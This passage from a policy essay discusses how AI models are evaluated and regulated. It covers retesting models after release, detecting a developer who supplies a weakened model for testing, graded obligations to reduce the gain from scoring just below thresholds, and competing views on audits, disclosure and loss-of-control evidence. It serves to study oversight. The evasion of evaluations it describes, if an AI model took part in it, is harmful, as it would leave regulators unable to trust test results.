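Repeating a test after release can reveal any differences between the version on sale and the one the developer tested. It also lets evaluators use any better methods found since the first test, as testers found for GPT-4 Turbo. If the evaluator buys access like an ordinary customer, as the West Virginia team did when it rented the Volkswagens it tested, the developer can't prepare a special version for the test.

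An AI model is harder to test this way than a car. The public version has safeguards, so an anonymous customer mostly measures how well it refuses. To measure the model's underlying ability, the evaluator needs a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply. The Commission can demand access to a model, but the developer then knows a test is coming. An evaluator could compare the two versions on harmless questions related to the dangerous subject. If the supplied version did much worse, that would suggest the developer had supplied a weaker model.

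Retesting is more useful for models that people use through the developer's own servers, where the developer can still add safeguards after a bad result, than for models that people have already downloaded. Nobody can recall a downloaded model the way a regulator can order a recall of cars. Retesting is also less suited to models that a developer uses only internally, because no outsider could buy access to them.

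### Smaller steps

Graded obligations would reduce the incentive to stay below a threshold without requiring regulators to detect more cheating or prove anyone's intentions. Spreading the $50 million of duties in the earlier example over ten thresholds would leave only $5 million to gain from scoring just below each one.

But AI scores may be too imprecise to support many steps. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, for example, spanned an elevenfold range. If obligations rose with each doubling of the time horizon, that interval would cover about three and a half steps, and the developer and regulator could argue over which one applied. The steps would also have to match safeguards that can be introduced in stages. Conversation filters, user checks and outside reviews can be, but partial protection against theft by a foreign intelligence service is of limited use.

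Graduated obligations work well with the rule that assumes the worst. A false alarm that costs $5 million is easier to accept than one that costs $50 million, so a regulator could be more cautious at each threshold.

### Audit, disclosure or science first?

Supporters of more scrutiny for AI developers disagree about what it should consist of. Some want it to resemble the oversight of older industries. Gyges argues for supervision that companies can't opt out of, and the Belfer Center researchers recommend formal rules for access, response, remediation and follow-up, modelled on food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. The evidence from those fields supports them on one point, because false reports fell when the party under test lost control over the tester. It gives less support to the idea that auditors can enforce any limit a company writes down, since technical services followed the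 European fuel test exactly and still produced misleading figures.

A second approach relies on disclosure and judgement. Ziosi describes SB 53 as "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, which government then checks. This suits a field where fixed tests quickly go out of date, and it doesn't give developers a number to aim just below. But at present the approach relies more on trust than on verification, and *Trust but Verify* concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

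Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks both groups' positions are premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk. She thinks the field first needs far more evidence, and that third parties should investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

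She gives three reasons. Competitors could copy one another's safety methods, which is hard to do through private channels. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could help set standards. And everyone could judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less from choosing a lenient one. The third reason partly addresses the problem of selection, because an evaluator that has to show its evidence will find it harder to hide leniency.

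The November redactions showed how much this depends on the companies. Anthropic's stated reason for them is plausible and would apply to much of the evidence Cotra wants. Waiting for the science is also risky if models become dangerous before researchers learn to measure the danger.

Her argument is about loss of control, and it is weaker for hacking, where evaluators can already give a model more attempts or a larger budget and see whether it breaks in. An auditor could therefore repeat a developer's test and reach a different answer. But a threshold for the acceleration of AI research depends on how fast the work would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own estimation method and still not know whether the estimate was right.
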